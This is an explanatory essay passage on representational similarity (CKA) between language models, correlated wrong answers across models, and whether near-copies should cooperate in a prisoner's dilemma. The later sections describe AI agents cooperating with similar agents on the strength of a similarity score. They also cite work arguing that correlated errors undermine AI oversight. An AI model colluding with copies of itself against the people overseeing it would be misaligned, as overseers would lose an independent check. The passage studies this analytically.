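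The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is less striking because the dividing line may not mark the point where a model chooses its answer. The researchers placed the line at the first layer where a linear probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. A model could settle on its answer earlier or later than that. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 after the dividing line. Some late divergence would be unsurprising anyway, because the last layers prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies may begin the same answer with different tokens.

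The most direct evidence on whether similar models answer alike comes from comparing the problems they answered the same way with those they answered differently. In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was higher on the problems where the two models disagreed. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these groups, which varied between pairs, and smaller groups have higher chance scores. For example, if two models with 4,096 independent units per layer agreed on 500 problems and disagreed on 300, the earlier formula would give chance scores of about 0.89 and 0.93. That difference is almost as large as the one observed. CKA also describes how a whole set of problems is arranged, so a score of 0.951 doesn't mean that the models processed any one problem in nearly the same way.

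Untrained models scored higher than trained ones. Width can't fully explain this, because their mutual nearest neighbour score was also higher (0.592 against 0.435), and that measure's chance level was below 0.01 with 800 problems. Untrained Transformers still combine the tokens they receive, so they probably respond similarly to prompts of similar length and wording. Whatever the cause, a CKA of around 0.86 between two trained language models is not evidence that they learned the same thing.

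Usama and Chang also trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict another model's success. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so it transferred very little information. As a causal test, they removed the probe's directions from a model's activations, and only 1.5% of the model's answers changed.

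The 1.5% figure comes from only five problems, the ones that all 14 models had solved. Five problems and 14 models give 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. In a larger test on problems that at least 10 models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed on average across eight models. The researchers interpret the low rates as a sign that the models share information about correctness without using it. But a model can choose an answer without using a prediction of its own success, and other directions that the models share could still determine what they answer.

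The difference between hard and easy problems also appeared in four base models, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the cause. Their CKA was 0.962 on problems none of them solved and 0.827 on problems all of them solved. (The paper gives the difference as 0.117, but these figures differ by 0.135.) The study is a good reason not to treat a high CKA as a sign that two language models will agree, but it is much weaker evidence that the models reason differently.

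### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' accuracies, and both are right or both are wrong on a fraction *o* of the questions, then

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), with *e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Here *e* is the agreement expected if the models' errors were independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time, *e* = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, *κ* = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, so their agreement exceeds chance by half the maximum possible amount.

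This version of kappa records only whether each answer is right, so two models that fail on the same questions get *κ* = 1 even if they always choose different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The table shows their results for two public collections of multiple-choice answers. The last column applies the kappa correction to the first two figures.

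| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% | 0.40 |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% | 0.34 |

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about capable models using its own measure, CAPA, which also accounts for the probabilities that models give to each option. In Kim's data, two related Llama models, one of which could also process images, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect from inherited weights. But two models from Google and the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, with no publicly stated connection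 between them.

Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to set the baseline. It first calculates how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, among the cases where at least one is wrong. It multiplies this by the probability that two wrong answers to the same question from the remaining models match. For two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, the first figure is 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18. If wrong answers from the other models match 70% of the time, the baseline is about 0.12. Only agreement above that would suggest that the two models share something the others don't.

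*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a different baseline, which shuffles the answers but keeps each model's preferences among the wrong options. One comparison between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model had only 12 questions that both got wrong, and the result wasn't statistically significant. The study also found that shared errors were often confident, and it mentions flawed questions as a possible cause. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as having made the same mistake.

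Correlated errors also matter when models decide by vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't show which one.

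Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants would have been unsuitable by any standard, so the models' shared quirks don't account for all of the 20%.

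None of these studies of correlated errors compared the models' activations. Kim's team suggests that similar representations may explain their results, but didn't test this. Shared training data could produce the same errors in models that work differently.

### The prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

Two AI systems with similar representations might also have reason to expect each other to make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

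In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that this can be a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that are evidence of something they can't influence. If the players are very alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's. Applied to neural networks, the argument goes as follows:

1. Two models have similar representations.
2. They therefore choose by the same procedure.
3. The choice of one is therefore evidence of the choice of the other.
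4. A model that cooperates can therefore expect the other to cooperate, and should do so.

The quickest way to see what the argument needs is to start from the payoffs. Let *c* be the probability that the other model cooperates if this one does, and *d* the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating gives an expected payoff of 2*c*, and defecting gives 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*. Cooperating is better if

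*c* − *d* > 1/2

If both models cooperate equally often, *c* − *d* is the same as Cohen's kappa for their choices. To see this, let each model cooperate with probability *p*, and let both cooperate with probability *s*. Then *c* = *s*/*p* and *d* = (*p* − *s*)/(1 − *p*), so

*c* − *d* = (*s* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The models make the same choice with probability 1 − 2(*p* − *s*). By chance, they would do so with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Putting these into the formula for kappa gives the same expression.

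Raw agreement can therefore be badly misleading. Two unrelated models that each cooperate 5% of the time make the same choice in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of games, but their kappa is 0. If one of them used 90.5% as the probability that the other would match any choice it made, it would calculate an expected payoff of 1.81 from cooperating and 1.19 from defecting. But the other model cooperates 5% of the time whatever the first one does, so the expected payoff is actually 0.10 from cooperating and 1.10 from defecting.

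Inferring a shared procedure from similar representations is the weakest part of the argument. Networks can have nearly identical activations but different readouts, and fine-tuning can change a decision by strengthening one small direction in the activations. ReSi's test with planted clues shows that common similarity measures can also miss a difference in procedure that the researchers deliberately created. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so we can infer that they share a procedure without a similarity score. But the copies may have different instructions, and one acting for a seller can decide differently from one acting for a buyer.

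Two models that run the same procedure can also make uncorrelated choices. Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution. If two exact copies each cooperate with a known probability of 0.5, and their samples are independent, their choices match only half the time and their kappa is 0. A model's choice can still be evidence about its copy's choice if the model is uncertain how often it cooperates. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that models of its type cooperate 90% of the time, or that they cooperate 10% of the time. If it cooperates, it should raise the probability of the first possibility to 0.9 and expect its copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. The difference of 0.64 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

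Whether a player should act on such evidence is a separate dispute. Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the best expected result given that one chooses it, which here can mean cooperating. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so a causal reasoner defects even against a perfect copy. Lewis took this side. Two copies that both reason causally would both defect, even though their choices would be perfectly correlated.

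No published study appears to have tested whether representational similarity between language models predicts matching choices in a game like this. The studies by Bo's team and the ReSi team come closest, but they compare the labels that classifiers give to images, texts and graphs. A direct test would compute similarity scores between many variants of one model and correlate them with the kappa of the variants' choices across many versions of the game.

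### Acting on a similarity signal

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) that players can benefit from a measure of similarity without any evidential reasoning. Each player chooses a policy, and both then see a number for how different the two policies are. A natural policy is to cooperate if the difference is below some threshold and defect otherwise. If both players adopt it, the difference is zero, so both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who switched to always defecting would raise the difference above the threshold, so the other would defect too, and the switch would lower that player's payoff from 2 to 1.

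Cooperation works here because a player's policy affects the signal, and the signal affects what the other player does. A causal reasoner can accept this. Under certain assumptions, the paper also proves results that support the intuition that players should cooperate with similar opponents rather than dissimilar ones. A policy of cooperating only with players who look different would be easy to exploit, since a defector could make itself look different.

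This theory assumes that a signal measuring the difference between the players' policies exists. To be useful, the signal must detect a player who plans to defect. If it does so with probability *q* and never wrongly flags an honest player, switching to defection gives an expected payoff of *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating gives 2, so the arrangement holds only if *q* is above 1/2. A signal based on CKA could fail this test, because networks A and B in the four-input example score 0.9999 but disagree on half of the inputs. A player could change the direction that decides its choice, keep a high score and receive a payoff of 3.

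Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models that they were playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another agent and gave them a similarity score between 0% and 100%, with ten trials for each score. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models cooperated more as the score rose, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and often reasoned causally, treating the other agent's choice as beyond its control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most when the score was 80%, in 70% of trials, and less at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

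In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. Most often they assumed that it would otherwise defect, and with the payoffs above that makes cooperation worthwhile for scores over 50%. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to 75%.

The researchers also calculated real scores for pairs of models, usually from how often the two gave the same response on a benchmark. These scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where they were much lower. The same pairs of models almost always defected when they received scores from that exam, but mostly cooperated when they received scores from moral dilemmas.

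The models also mostly ignored where a score came from. When the researchers told five of them that the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified it as meaningless, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of trials, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other player will behave. Raw agreement on a benchmark is weak evidence of that because it isn't corrected for chance. Two unrelated models could agree on 95% of a set of moral questions if each question had an obvious answer, and most of the models in the experiment would cooperate at that score.
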